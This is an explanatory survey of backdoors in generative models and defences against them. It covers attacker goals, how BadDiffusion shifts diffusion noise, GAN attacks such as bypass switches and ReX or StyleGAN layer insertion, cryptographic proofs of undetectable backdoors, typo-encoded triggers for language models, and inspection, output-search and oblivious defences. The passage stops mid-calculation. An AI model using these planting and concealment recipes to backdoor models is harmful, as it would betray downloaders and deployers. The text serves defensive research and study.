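# Defences against backdoors in generative models

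## Backdoors in generative models and what a defence must achieve

A backdoor is behaviour that someone hides in a machine-learning model during training and that appears only when the input contains a secret pattern, called the trigger. On clean inputs, which lack the trigger, the model works normally. Most early research on backdoors dealt with classifiers, models that sort inputs into categories, where the trigger makes the model assign a wrong label. For example, a face-recognition system with a backdoor might let in a stranger who wears a particular pair of glasses. In generative models, which produce images, sound or text, the trigger makes the model produce an output that the attacker chose in advance, called the target. The target could be an obscene picture or a batch of biased synthetic training data.

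Defence lags behind attack in this field. *Safety at Scale* (2025) surveys 574 technical papers on the safety of large models, covering backdoors and other kinds of attack, and classes 60% as work on attacks and 40% as work on defences. *BackdoorDM* (Lin, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for backdoors in image generators, implements nine attacks and four defences.

### Where the trigger enters

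A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of two neural networks trained against each other. The generator turns a list of random numbers, called the latent vector, into an image. The discriminator learns to distinguish these images from real ones, while the generator learns to produce images that the discriminator classifies as real. After training, users keep the generator and give it a new latent vector for each new image. In a backdoored GAN, the trigger is a particular latent vector or a set of them.

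A variational autoencoder (VAE) also generates images from a latent vector. Its encoder compresses a real image into a latent vector, and its decoder rebuilds the image from that vector. To generate a new image, the user skips the encoder and gives the decoder a random latent vector, so the trigger goes in at the same point as in a GAN.

A diffusion model starts from random noise, the size of the finished image or of a compressed version of it, and removes the noise over many small steps. The trigger can be a pattern that the attacker adds to the starting noise, such as a grey square or a pair of eyeglasses. Text-to-image models such as Stable Diffusion also take a caption, and a word or even a single character in it can be the trigger. *VillanDiffusion* (Chou, Chen and Ho, 2023) planted triggers of both kinds.

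A language model writes by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) from the text so far. The trigger for a backdoor in such a model is a word or phrase in the prompt. Masked diffusion language models, a newer kind that starts from a row of blanks and fills them in over several passes, can also have backdoors, which *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) addresses.

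### The attacker's two aims

Rawat, Levacher and Sinn (2021), in *The Devil is in the GAN*, wrote down what the attacker wants as two conditions. Take a generator $G^*$ that turns latent vectors into data. The user draws latent vectors from a distribution $P_{\text{sample}}$, usually a standard normal, and expects outputs that follow $P_{\text{data}}$, the distribution of, say, photographs of faces. The attacker chooses two more distributions, $P_{\text{trigger}}$ over latent vectors and $P_{\text{target}}$ over outputs, and wants:

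- Target fidelity: $G^*(Z^*) \sim P_{\text{target}}$ when $Z^* \sim P_{\text{trigger}}$.
- Stealth: $G^*(Z) \sim P_{\text{data}}$ when $Z \sim P_{\text{sample}}$.

A backdoored generator must produce the attacker's target when the input contains the trigger, and otherwise produce what a generator without the backdoor would have produced. In the simplest attack, the attacker's trigger distribution is a single latent vector and the target distribution is a single image.

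Rawat and colleagues show that if the target lies entirely outside the normal data (a stop sign from a generator of faces), perfect stealth requires the triggers to have probability zero under ordinary sampling. A single point in a continuous latent space of 100 dimensions meets this condition, even if it sits among ordinary latent vectors. A user can sample for years without drawing that point.

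In *How to Backdoor Diffusion Models?*, Chou, Chen and Ho (2022) set the same two aims for diffusion models, but call fidelity "high specificity" and stealth "high utility". Most defences for diffusion models try to beat their attack, BadDiffusion.

The position of the trigger affects who can activate it. Anyone can type a word into a prompt, but a latent vector or a field of starting noise normally comes from the operator's own random number generator, which outsiders can't access directly. Rawat and colleagues describe a way round this, in which the attacker publishes the model with example code that fixes the random seed, and chooses as the trigger a vector that this seed will produce. Rawat and colleagues also argue that the attacker may not need to activate the trigger at all. They expect that a compliance officer who learned that a deployed model could produce illegal images would shut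 it down and order a check of everything built with it. They cite no case of this, but the prediction explains why a defender might care about a trigger that nobody can activate.

### How BadDiffusion shifts the noise

Several defences exploit the exact mathematics of BadDiffusion, which starts from the ordinary diffusion model in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (DDPM; Ho, Jain and Abbeel, 2020).

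Training runs in the opposite direction from generation. It takes a real image $x_0$, with pixel values scaled to lie between −1 and 1, and adds a little Gaussian noise at each of $T = 1000$ steps. If step $t$ adds noise of variance $\beta_t$, write $\alpha_t = 1 - \beta_t$ and let $\bar\alpha_t$ be the product of all the $\alpha$'s up to step $t$. Then one formula gives the noisy image at any step without running through the earlier ones:

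$$q(x_t \mid x_0) = \mathcal{N}\big(\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0,\ (1-\bar\alpha_t)I\big)$$

Equivalently, $x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is standard normal noise. Ho and colleagues increased $\beta_t$ linearly from 0.0001 to 0.02. By the last step, the weight on the original image has fallen to about 0.006, and the rest is noise centred on zero.

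A neural network $\epsilon_\theta$ then learns to look at $x_t$ and guess which noise went into it:

$$L = \mathbb{E}_{t,x_0,\epsilon}\,\big\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t)\big\|^2$$

To generate an image, a procedure called the sampler starts from pure noise and calls the network repeatedly, each time removing part of the noise that the network predicts. Every prediction also implies an estimate of the finished image, $\hat{x}_0 = (x_t - \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon_\theta)/\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}$. *A Theoretical Perspective on DDPM* (2026) points out that a network that minimises its error on the noise also minimises its error on this estimate. At any given step, the two errors differ only by a fixed factor.

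BadDiffusion leaves this process alone for clean training examples and swaps in another for the poisoned ones. Let $x'_0$ be the target picture and let $r$ be a training image with the trigger stamped on it. The altered process is

$$q(x'_t \mid x'_0) = \mathcal{N}\big(\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x'_0 + (1-\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t})\,r,\ (1-\bar\alpha_t)I\big)$$

The only change is the extra term in the mean, and the amount of noise at each step is the same as in an ordinary DDPM. An ordinary DDPM fades an image into noise centred on zero, whereas BadDiffusion cross-fades the target into the trigger image as the noise builds up. The mean is all target at the start, about 28% target and 72% trigger image halfway through with the schedule of Ho and colleagues, and almost all trigger image at the end.

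The network has learned to reverse both noising processes, and during generation the centre of the starting noise determines which one it reverses. Noise centred on zero leads to a normal picture, while noise with the trigger added leads to the target. Chou and colleagues use the standard sampler and change only the starting noise.

The shift also changes what the network outputs. On a poisoned example, the training target is $\epsilon + c_t r$ instead of $\epsilon$, and the coefficient in the BadDiffusion loss simplifies to $c_t = \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}/(1+\sqrt{\alpha_t})$. This coefficient is close to one half while the image is mostly noise and falls towards zero as the image clears. Adding the trigger to the input therefore moves the network's output by a predictable fraction of the trigger.

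*Elijah* (An, Chou and colleagues, 2023) compared the three attacks on noise-to-image diffusion models that existed at the time (BadDiffusion, VillanDiffusion and TrojDiff) and found that all three plant a shift tied to the trigger. The attacker has to maintain this shift at every step, or the process drifts away before it reaches the target. A defender can therefore search for the shift. Searching for a shift in the noise doesn't reveal triggers in captions, because they leave the starting noise unchanged.

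### Who supplies the model, and what the defender holds

Nearly all of this research assumes that the victim downloads the model. Training a good generator from scratch is expensive. According to Rawat and colleagues, training StyleGAN, which generates high-resolution faces, takes up to 40 days of GPU time. So companies take a ready-made model from a public repository such as Hugging Face, often one that a stranger has already fine-tuned (trained further on other data). An attacker can plant a backdoor in a clean model by fine-tuning it, then upload the result with an honest-looking description. In the scenario of Chou and colleagues, the user measures the quality of the downloaded model's images and accepts the model if the quality matches the description. This check covers only clean inputs, and stealthy backdoors are designed to pass it.

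What the defender has to work with varies a good deal from paper to paper, and published results depend on it:

- Weights. Rawat and colleagues and An and colleagues both assume white-box access, meaning access to the model's weights and internal computations. For GANs there is a strong reason to insist on it, since an attacker can bolt a second generator onto an honest one with a switch between them, and no amount of output testing will turn that up.
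- Clean data. The user in *VillanDiffusion* holds part of the clean training set. An and colleagues need no real images at all, because they can have the suspect model generate its own.
- A guess at the target. Rawat and colleagues allow that the defender may have samples of the target or know some of its features. This helps enormously when it is true.
- Query access or logs. An outside auditor may see only finished images. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Sentinel*, propose a "grey-box" compromise in which the company running the model keeps its weights secret but hands over the noise predictions from each sampling step, plus 500 clean samples for comparison.

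The grey-box arrangement relies on an honest operator. This fits the scenario Wang and colleagues describe, in which the company is itself the victim of a poisoned download, but an operator who planted the backdoor could forge the logs.

The defender normally does not know the trigger. The defender also cannot train a replacement from scratch because, as Rawat and colleagues remark, someone with the data, computers and skill to do that would not have downloaded the model.

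### Four different jobs

"Defending against backdoors" covers four jobs, and a method can do one of them well and be useless for the others.

Detecting a bad model means deciding before deployment whether it contains a backdoor. A user who finds one can throw the model away, but An and colleagues note that this also loses everything useful the model had learned.

Triggered-input detection runs while the model is in use. The system checks each request, or its effect inside the model, and blocks suspicious ones. A false alarm means refusing a legitimate user, which can happen thousands of times a day.

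Suppressing the backdoor at use means running the model so that the trigger stops working, without changing the weights. Clipping pixel values during sampling, a defence Chou and colleagues found by accident, works this way. It requires no knowledge of the trigger or the target, or even a suspicion that there is a backdoor. But the backdoor is still in the weights, and the trigger works again for anyone who runs the model without the defence.

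Removing the backdoor means changing the weights, by pruning neurons or training further, until the trigger has no effect. These changes can also degrade the model's other behaviour.

One job often uses the result of another. An and colleagues reconstruct a trigger, then use it both to decide whether the model has a backdoor and to remove that backdoor. Wang and colleagues have the auditor detect triggered inputs and note the sampling steps where those inputs behave abnormally. The company then retrains the model at those steps only. An early mistake spoils the later jobs. If the reconstructed trigger is wrong, for example, the removal step trains the model to ignore the wrong pattern.

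Lin and colleagues sort defences into two groups, input-level and model-level, and put the detection of both bad models and triggered inputs in the input-level group. This is too coarse for someone choosing a defence, because a scan before deployment and a filter on live requests require different resources and fail in different ways.

### Why defences for classifiers do not carry over

Classifiers have had backdoor defences for years, but most depend on labels, which makes them hard to reuse for generative models. A typical defence searches, for each label, for a small pattern that flips other inputs to that label. If one label needs a far smaller pattern than the rest, it is probably the attacker's target. Another version adds the reconstructed pattern to clean images and reports a backdoor if the share that change label exceeds a threshold such as 90%.

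As An and colleagues explain, a diffusion model has no labels to flip, and the defender does not know the target, so the defender cannot count flipped labels or outputs that match the target. Trying every possible target is also infeasible. A classifier for CIFAR10, a standard collection of 60,000 tiny colour photographs in ten categories, has ten possible targets, while a generator of images that size has $256^{3072}$, one for every possible picture.

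Generators of this kind do not report confidence scores either, which Rawat and colleagues list among the basic differences from classifiers. A method that looks for suspiciously confident answers therefore cannot be applied to a GAN's images. Language models are a partial exception because they assign a probability to every possible next token, and a defender with access to those probabilities can use them. But the backdoor's target may be a whole passage or a general change in how the model responds, and nobody can list all such targets in advance.

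Backdoors in generative models can also have more kinds of target than a wrong label. Lin and colleagues distinguish five in diffusion models: a fixed image, a patch pasted onto an otherwise normal image, an extra object, one object in place of another, and a change of style. A test that checks whether the same picture appears every time may catch the fixed image, but it is unlikely to catch a backdoor that turns dogs into cats and leaves the rest of the scene as the caption describes it. *Responsible Diffusion* (2025), a survey, adds that generation takes many steps, happens in a high-dimensional space, and is often controlled by text, and defences designed for classifiers account for none of these.

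The ideas behind classifier defences mostly carry over to generative models. Researchers still reconstruct triggers, prune neurons and retrain on clean data, and Chou and colleagues tried a classifier defence that perturbs the weights with noise. The scoring does not carry over, so researchers need a new way to tell whether each defence worked.

### How to measure success

One result from Chou and colleagues illustrates the two main measures. They used BadDiffusion to implant a backdoor in a DDPM already trained on CIFAR10, fine-tuning it with 20% of the training examples altered (the "poison rate"). The trigger was a grey square ("Grey Box") and the target was a fixed picture labelled "Corner".

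| Model | FID | Target error |
|---|---|---|
| Clean pre-trained model | 14.83 | 0.106 |
| Backdoored model, 20% poison rate | 12.86 | 0.000148 |

The Fréchet inception distance (FID) measures how far generated images are from real ones, and lower is better. An image-recognition network extracts features from both sets of images, and FID is the distance between the two sets of features, each summarised by its mean and covariance. Here FID compares 10,000 images generated from clean inputs with the 50,000 CIFAR10 training images. The backdoored model scores better than the clean one, so a user who checks FID would prefer the backdoored model. This does not show that backdoors improve image quality, because the backdoored model had 50 extra rounds of training. Chou and colleagues gave a clean model the same 50 rounds as a control, but they report its FID as about 28.59 and call that better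 than the clean pre-trained model, so either the number or the description is wrong.

FID values are comparable only when computed with the same set-up. Ho and colleagues scored their CIFAR10 model at 3.17 against the training images and 5.24 against the test images.

Target error is the squared difference between the target and what the model produces on a triggered input, so a defence tries to raise it. Chou and colleagues average it over all pixels and over 10,000 triggered inputs. A clean model scores 0.106 because its output is unrelated to the target, so a defence that lifts the error from 0.000148 to around 0.1 has done about all it can. The clean model's error depends on the target and is 0.241 for a picture of a hat and 0.338 for a shoe, so the same error can mean complete success for one target and partial success for another. At a poison rate of 5%, the Grey Box and Corner pair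 gives 0.0532, half the clean value. Chou and colleagues count 5% as enough in most of their settings, which seems generous for this pair.

Rawat and colleagues sum the squared differences, whereas BadDiffusion's figures are averages. A CIFAR10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so an average of 0.000148 would become a sum of about 0.45 on the same pixel scale. Some papers also report structural similarity (SSIM), where higher values mean a closer match to the target and 1 means a perfect copy. The backdoored model in the table scores 0.996.

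Neither target error nor FID is very informative alone. A defence that ruins the model also produces a high target error, and the damage is visible only in the FID.

The usual measure for language models, and for targets other than one fixed picture, is the attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs on which the model produces the target behaviour. The measured rate depends on who or what judges the outputs. Lin and colleagues tested an attack called EvilEdit, which makes a text-to-image model draw a cat where the caption asks for a dog. Its success rate was 37.1% when an image classifier judged the pictures and 61.1% when the language model GPT-4o judged them by answering questions about them.

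Evaluating a method that detects backdoored models or triggered inputs requires two figures, the share of bad cases it catches and the share of clean cases it flags by mistake (the false positive rate). Accuracy alone can make a poor detector look good. If one request in a thousand carries a trigger, a filter that flags nothing is 99.9% accurate.

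## Inspecting a model's structure and internal behaviour

A defender with white-box access can start looking for a backdoor by examining the model's architecture and weights, before generating any images. Rawat and colleagues call this static inspection. They pair it with dynamic inspection, in which the defender runs the model and records its internal behaviour. Neither requires guessing the trigger or the target. But nearly every warning sign they list also occurs in models without backdoors, so finding one justifies closer inspection but is not enough to reject the model.

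### Signs in the architecture and the weights

A simple generator passes the latent vector through one chain of layers. If a second path runs beside this chain and joins it near the output, an attacker may have added that path to produce the target output. Many clean networks also branch. Residual networks add each layer's input to its output, and some generators switch between outputs according to a user-supplied class label. A branch is much more suspicious if the model selects it by comparing the latent vector with a stored value.

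An attacker can also hide the second path inside the layers. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights. Large rectangular blocks of zeros in that matrix mean one group of neurons never passes anything to another, so the layer contains two separate networks. Legitimate design choices produce similar patterns, such as grouped convolutions, which split a layer into independent parts to save computation, and deleting weights to make a model smaller.

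Each neuron also adds a constant, its bias, and extreme biases can be a sign that the network was trained to handle a trigger far outside the normal range. Rawat and colleagues tried a trigger whose 100 entries all equal 100. Its length is 1,000, while an ordinary latent vector of 100 standard normal numbers has a length of about 10. Random sampling will never produce this trigger, which helps hide the backdoor, but the early layers may need unusual weights and biases to handle it. Badly scaled training data could also lead to unusual weights and biases.

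Many searches for backdoors follow the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the input changes the output fastest. An attacker can obscure the gradient and spoil these searches with layers that add randomness, layers that round numbers off, or an exponential followed by a logarithm, which cancel each other out. A pair of operations that cancel out is more suspicious than randomness or rounding, which are common in models without backdoors. StyleGAN, for example, adds random noise at many layers to vary fine details such as hair, and engineers round numbers to fit models onto small devices.

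The last static sign is excess capacity, meaning more neurons than the task seems to need. A backdoored generator has to learn a second job, and *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks* (2025) attributes backdoors to spare learning capacity. The defender can compare the model's size with published models for similar tasks, but those vary widely. Rawat and colleagues experimented with two honest generators of handwritten digits, a GAN with more than 2.3 million parameters and a VAE with 195,000, and their attacks worked on the smaller model as well.

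### Signs in the running model

To inspect a model dynamically, the defender feeds in many ordinary latent vectors and looks for neurons that stay inactive. Such neurons may respond only to the trigger, and fine-pruning, a defence originally designed for classifiers, removes them. But a neuron can also be inactive because it stopped working during training, or because it responds to something rare, such as an unusual hat. Many generators also have no sharp boundary between active and inactive neurons. The GANs that Rawat and colleagues attacked use a "leaky" activation function that lets a small signal through even when a neuron is nominally off, so the defender has to choose a threshold.

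The defender can also compute gradients for many inputs and check whether they vanish, explode or change at random. This catches gradient masking that isn't obvious from the list of layers. Harmless components can also produce such gradients. When Rawat and colleagues attacked WaveGAN, a generator of short audio clips, the original model's final sound filter gave such poor gradients that they had to work around it to plant their backdoor.

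Finally, the defender can make small random changes to the weights or the inputs and check whether the outputs change sharply. A backdoored generator has to switch from normal images to the target within a tiny distance of the trigger, and such an abrupt change suggests that someone trained the network for an unusual purpose. But a test that starts from random latent vectors will almost never land close enough to the trigger to detect it. Generators without a backdoor can also be sensitive to small changes, because developers don't usually train them with dropout, which switches neurons off at random during training and so stops the output from depending too heavily on any one of them.

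Rawat and colleagues recommend these dynamic checks but leave them out of their comparison of attacks and defences. They give no figures for how often the checks would detect a backdoor or wrongly flag a model without one.

### The attacks

The simplest attack is the computation bypass, which places a benign generator beside a malicious one and switches between them. BAAAN, an earlier attack by Salem and colleagues, trains one generator against two discriminators, one comparing its images with real data and the other comparing them with the target.

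Rawat and colleagues added three attacks of their own. All three minimise a loss of the form

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{stealth}} + \lambda\,\big\|G^*(z_{\text{trigger}}) - x_{\text{target}}\big\|^2$$

where $z_{\text{trigger}}$ is the trigger, $x_{\text{target}}$ is the target image and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the attacker's two aims. The attacks differ in the stealth term and in which weights they train. TrAIL (training with adversarial loss) trains a generator from scratch and uses the ordinary generator loss for stealth. ReD (retraining with distillation) starts from a finished honest generator and penalises any difference from its outputs on ordinary latent vectors. ReX (retraining with expansion) uses the same penalty but freezes the original weights, adds new neurons and trains only those.

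| Attack | What the attacker needs | Static sign |
|---|---|---|
| Computation bypass | A finished generator | A parallel path and a switch |
| BAAAN | Training data and the GAN training procedure | None listed |
| TrAIL | Training data and the generator's loss | None listed |
| ReD | A finished generator | None listed |
| ReX | A finished generator | Blocks of zeros, for an expert who looks |

As with BadDiffusion, image quality does not help detect the backdoor. On CIFAR10, the GAN without a backdoor has an FID of 51.4, and the versions backdoored with ReD and ReX have FIDs of 51.5 and 51.6.

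### Two cases: the bypass and StyleGAN

The bypass is a perfect attack by the standards of anyone who looks only at outputs. If $G$ is the honest generator and $G_{\text{target}}$ is the malicious one, the combined model is

$$G^*(z) = \begin{cases} G_{\text{target}}(z) & \text{if } z \text{ is a trigger} \\ G(z) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A backdoored generator can contain the honest generator, a second generator, and a test on the input that chooses between them. On every ordinary latent vector, it runs the honest generator and so produces exactly the same image. But its computation graph, a diagram of which operations feed into which, shows both generators and the test, a structure that standard GANs don't have.

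ReX hides the second network better. Suppose the attacker expands several layers in a row. In the middle layers, the original weights $W$ and the new weights $W^*$ form the matrix

$$\begin{pmatrix} W & 0 \\ 0 & W^* \end{pmatrix}$$

The zeros stop the new neurons from interfering with the old ones. Rawat and colleagues doubled the size of every internal layer in their small models, so about half the entries in each middle matrix are zero. An attacker could shuffle the neurons to break up the pattern without changing any output, but half the entries would still be zero, and a short program could sort the neurons back into their two groups.

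The StyleGAN version does not have this weakness. StyleGAN first turns the latent vector into an intermediate vector of 512 numbers, then sends identical copies of it to 18 points in the network that draws the face. If those 18 vectors are allowed to differ, they can encode pictures unrelated to faces. Rawat and colleagues found 18 vectors that encode a stop sign. They replaced the copying step with a fully connected layer and trained it to output those vectors for the trigger and something close to the usual copies for any other input.

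The new layer has 512 inputs and 18 × 512 outputs, adding 4.7 million parameters to the original 26.2 million. Rawat and colleagues call this 18% increase substantial but not enough to raise an alarm at once. Because the attack adds a single layer, there are no middle layers to hold blocks of zeros, and the weights look normal. The whole attack took less than a day on one GPU, a small fraction of the time needed to train StyleGAN. It changed the pixel values of ordinary faces by just over 2% on average.

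Rawat and colleagues conclude that only searching the outputs for the target seems able to find this backdoor. They are slightly too pessimistic about inspection if the defender knows the original design.

The published StyleGAN has no trained layer at that point, so a layer-by-layer comparison would reveal the added layer. The comparison would not show whether the layer is malicious, because people often modify StyleGAN for legitimate reasons.

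### A limit from cryptography

The TrAIL and ReD attacks leave the model's architecture unchanged, and static inspection catches neither. A better inspection method might catch them, but Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that certain classifiers can contain backdoors that no practical inspection can detect, provided that some well-known mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe.

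Their definition compares two ways of training. Let $h$ be a classifier from the honest procedure and $\tilde h$ one from the attacker's procedure. A test $A$ examines a model and outputs 1 if it judges the model backdoored. The backdoor is undetectable if every test that runs in polynomial time (roughly, every practical test) satisfies

$$\big|\Pr[A(h)=1] - \Pr[A(\tilde h)=1]\big| \le \text{a negligible amount}$$

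If a backdoor is undetectable, a test that flags nearly all backdoored models must also flag nearly all honest ones. Under black-box undetectability, the test can only send inputs and read outputs, while under white-box undetectability it receives the architecture, every weight and, in this paper, the training data.

The black-box theorem covers every classifier. The attacker again adds a bypass, this time a circuit that checks whether part of the input is a valid digital signature of the rest and changes the answer if it is. Only someone with the secret key can produce a valid signature, so nobody else can find an input on which the backdoored classifier differs from the original. The theorem assumes only that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute and hard to reverse. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues, 2026) points out that anyone who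 reads the weights can easily find the signature checker.

The main white-box theorem covers Random Fourier Features, a method from 2007 for training a network with one hidden layer:

$$h(x) = \operatorname{sign}\Big(\sum_i w_i \cos\big(2\pi(\langle g_i, x\rangle + b_i)\big)\Big)$$

The method draws the vectors $g_i$ from a normal distribution and trains only the weights $w_i$. The attacker follows the same procedure but draws the $g_i$ from a different distribution, in which the inner product of each $g_i$ with a secret vector $k$ is very close to a whole number plus one half. Adding $k$ to an input then shifts every cosine by about half a period, which flips the sign of each cosine and therefore the classifier's answer.

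To detect this backdoor, an inspector has to distinguish the attacker's vectors from ordinary random ones. The attacker's vectors look ordinary in every direction except the secret one, along which they bunch into thin, evenly spaced layers. Cryptographers call this distribution "Gaussian pancakes" because of the layers. Finding them without knowing the direction is a version of the continuous learning with errors problem, and an efficient solution would also solve high-dimensional lattice problems that post-quantum encryption relies on.

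A second white-box theorem covers networks with one hidden layer of random ReLU neurons, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged. The backdoored network's weights vary slightly more than a clean network's along a secret direction that involves only a few of the inputs. The theorem relies on the assumption that finding such a direction, a problem called sparse PCA, is hard. Eggen and colleagues note that this guarantee is weaker, because the inspector's advantage shrinks towards zero but not fast enough to be negligible in the cryptographic sense.

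Both white-box theorems are about classifiers whose hidden layer keeps its random starting weights, so they don't cover GANs, diffusion models, language models or even classifiers trained in the usual way. Goldwasser and colleagues (2022) write more broadly that detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible under standard assumptions, but they proved this for an inspector who has the weights only in the two cases above.

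The Random Fourier Features backdoor also has practical drawbacks. Anyone who sees the same input with and without the trigger can get the key by subtracting one from the other. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) adds that someone without the key can efficiently do better than the attacker at finding small changes that fool the classifier, so the key gives its owner no real advantage.

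The backdoor is easy to build, however. Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026) built it with two standard Python libraries in *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, and their statistical tests of the weights and outputs found no difference from clean models. These few tests don't show that the backdoor would pass every possible test. The evidence for that is still the hardness assumption, which they did not examine.

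### Language models and deeper networks

*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) extended white-box undetectability to deep networks, under the strong assumption that every developer, including honest ones, scrambles the finished model before release to protect trade secrets. The developer converts the network into a circuit of logic gates, applies a cryptographic technique called indistinguishability obfuscation, and converts the result back into a network. If two circuits of the same size give the same output on every input, no practical test can distinguish their obfuscated versions.

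The attacker inserts a backdoor into the circuit before obfuscation. The circuit stores a long number and activates the backdoor when the input contains a short seed that a pseudorandom generator expands into that number. If the stored number were truly random, almost certainly no seed would produce it, so the backdoor could never activate and the circuit would behave exactly like one without a backdoor. Obfuscation would then make the two circuits indistinguishable. No practical test can distinguish a pseudorandom number from a random one, so the working backdoor is just as well hidden.

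For a language model, the seed has to be in the text of the prompt. Kalavasis and colleagues assume that bits can be hidden in a prompt without changing its apparent meaning, for example with deliberate typos, where a correct spelling stands for 0 and a misspelling for 1. They describe their constructions as purely theoretical, and Bogdanov and colleagues say this kind of obfuscation is still far too inefficient to use. The theorem therefore has little bearing on the language models that people download today, whose developers do not obfuscate them in this way. The obfuscation itself would also make a model suspicious.

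Eggen and colleagues describe another backdoor construction, by Draguns and colleagues, that builds cryptographic functions directly into a transformer, the standard architecture for language models. Even an inspector with the weights cannot trigger the backdoor's behaviour. The construction does not hide that something is there, though, so an inspector could reject the model without learning what the backdoor does.

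Work on more realistic networks has concentrated on image classifiers. In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors in trained classifiers, including vision transformers, and proved them undetectable if sparse PCA is hard. Three existing detectors did little better than guessing, with a mean advantage of 0.12 on a scale where 0 is chance. The proof compares the backdoored model with a copy of the clean model to which the attacker has added random noise. Eggen and colleagues object that normal training does not produce such weights. Choudhary and colleagues anticipate this objection and argue that a fair detector should not reject a working model without a backdoor, even if it contains added noise. That is reasonable for a detector, but a cautious repository could refuse all noisy models and lose very little.

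Eggen and colleagues avoid the added noise by strengthening a direction that the trained network already uses to separate two classes. They conjecture that this is undetectable but do not prove it.

Bogdanov and colleagues give the strongest guarantee, but for a different kind of backdoor, one that lets the attacker change any input drastically while barely changing the output. The guarantee requires that the first layer be a fixed random matrix that compresses the input, that the later layers neither stretch nor shrink distances too much, and that the inputs be whole numbers. Even an inspector with unlimited computing power then has only a small chance of telling a backdoored model from an honest one, and that chance falls as the first layer compresses more. Honest models of this type also have pairs of very different inputs with nearly the same output, so the attacker's only advantage is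 knowing one of these pairs.

No theorem of this kind exists for the image generators studied in this field. For language models, *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures in Natural Language Processing Models* (Cheng, Wu and colleagues, 2023) found that even defences without proofs mostly deal with text classification and neglect models that generate text.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

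One response to the theorems is to prevent the tampering. The attacker in the Random Fourier Features construction changes only the random numbers, so a client can get a clean model by supplying those numbers and requiring a cryptographic proof that the trainer used them. Goldwasser and colleagues (2022) point out that producing the proof takes much more computation than the training, and that the method only suits clients who rent computing power to run a known procedure. It doesn't protect someone who downloads a finished model.

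Further training on clean data might also damage a backdoor that nobody can detect. Goldwasser and colleagues (2022) show that an attacker can prevent this by rebuilding any network with one extra layer so that its gradient is zero for every training objective, which means gradient descent never changes the weights. However, a defender could easily notice this by checking the gradients, which would all be zero.

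Another proposed defence adds random noise to several copies of each input and averages the model's answers, which cancels any trigger much smaller than the noise. An attacker who knows the amount of noise can choose a larger trigger. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) point out in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* that an attacker can also corrupt the model's answers throughout the neighbourhood of a chosen input, so that averaging over that neighbourhood returns the wrong answer.

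Their alternative is to query the model on inputs far from the suspicious one. They compare it to washing your hands, which removes germs you can't see and does no harm if there are none. For example, suppose a program adds numbers modulo $n$ but gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. To compute $x + y$, the user picks a random number $u$, has the program compute $x + u$ and $y - u$, and then has it add the two results, so that $u$ cancels out. Each of the three additions has about a 15% chance of being wrong, so the final result is right more than half the time. Repeating the process with new values of $u$ and taking the majority answer makes errors rare. Tampering with the answer to $x + y$ itself doesn't matter, because the program almost never receives that input.

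Goldwasser and colleagues (2024) prove that the same idea works for some machine-learning tasks. If the correct labels are close to a linear or polynomial function of the input, the defender can get a safe answer for a given input by combining the model's answers at random points related to it. If the labels are yes-or-no and depend on only a few inputs or follow a shallow decision tree, the defender can build a whole clean model. The defender needs no access to the weights. The proofs assume a simple pattern in the correct labels, but nothing about the model that the defender can't check. The paper also shows that no method of this kind works for every task.

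Goldwasser and colleagues (2024) discuss a related model by Christiano, Hilton, Lecomte and Xu with nearly the opposite assumptions. In it, the attacker chooses the task, the input to classify is random, and the defender can read the weights. Defence is possible in some of these cases and impossible in others.

None of these proofs applies to a GAN. The addition trick works because $x + y$ has one correct answer, which the defender can compute another way, whereas a latent vector has no correct image. A defender can still clean a generator without first detecting a backdoor, by retraining it, pruning it or clipping its intermediate images, but can only test by experiment whether the cleaning worked.

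## Searching a model's outputs for hidden targets

A defender who finds nothing wrong with the weights can generate images and look for the attacker's target among them. Rawat and colleagues proved that many backdoored generators must sometimes produce abnormal images even without the trigger. But these images can be so rare that no practical amount of random sampling will find one.

### Why a backdoor leaks

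The proof relies on four conditions:

- The trigger lies within the range of latent vectors that a user could draw.
- Every target image differs from every normal image by at least some distance $\epsilon > 0$.
- The generator is continuous, meaning that a small enough change in the latent vector causes only a small change in the image.
- The generator produces the target when it receives the trigger.

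If all four hold, a random latent vector has a nonzero probability of producing an image outside the normal data. Rawat and colleagues call this the detection probability.

Because the generator is continuous, every latent vector close enough to the trigger gives an image less than $\epsilon$ away from the target. None of these images can be normal, since normal images are all at least $\epsilon$ away from the target. The latent vectors that produce them fill a small region around the trigger, and a Gaussian distribution gives every such region positive probability, even though the trigger itself has probability zero.

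An attacker can avoid the leak by breaking one of the conditions. The computation bypass switches from one generator to another exactly at the trigger, so it isn't continuous and never leaks. An attacker could also tell users to draw latent vectors from an unusual distribution with gaps, and hide the trigger in a gap, so Rawat and colleagues treat a non-standard sampling distribution, such as a mixture of many Gaussians, as a warning sign. The target can also lie inside the normal data. *TEMPO-Diffusion* (Aiken, Branco and colleagues, 2026) describes a diffusion-model attack of this kind.

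Even when all four conditions hold, the leak may be far too small to find. Rawat and colleagues give an example in which every entry of the trigger is positive and the target leaks so badly that every latent vector with only positive entries gives an abnormal image. Mathematicians call this region the positive orthant. Each entry of a standard normal vector is positive with probability one half, independently of the others, so a vector with $d$ entries lands in the region with probability $2^{-d}$. For $d = 128$, a common choice, this is

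$$2^{-128} \approx 2.9 \times 10^{-39}$$

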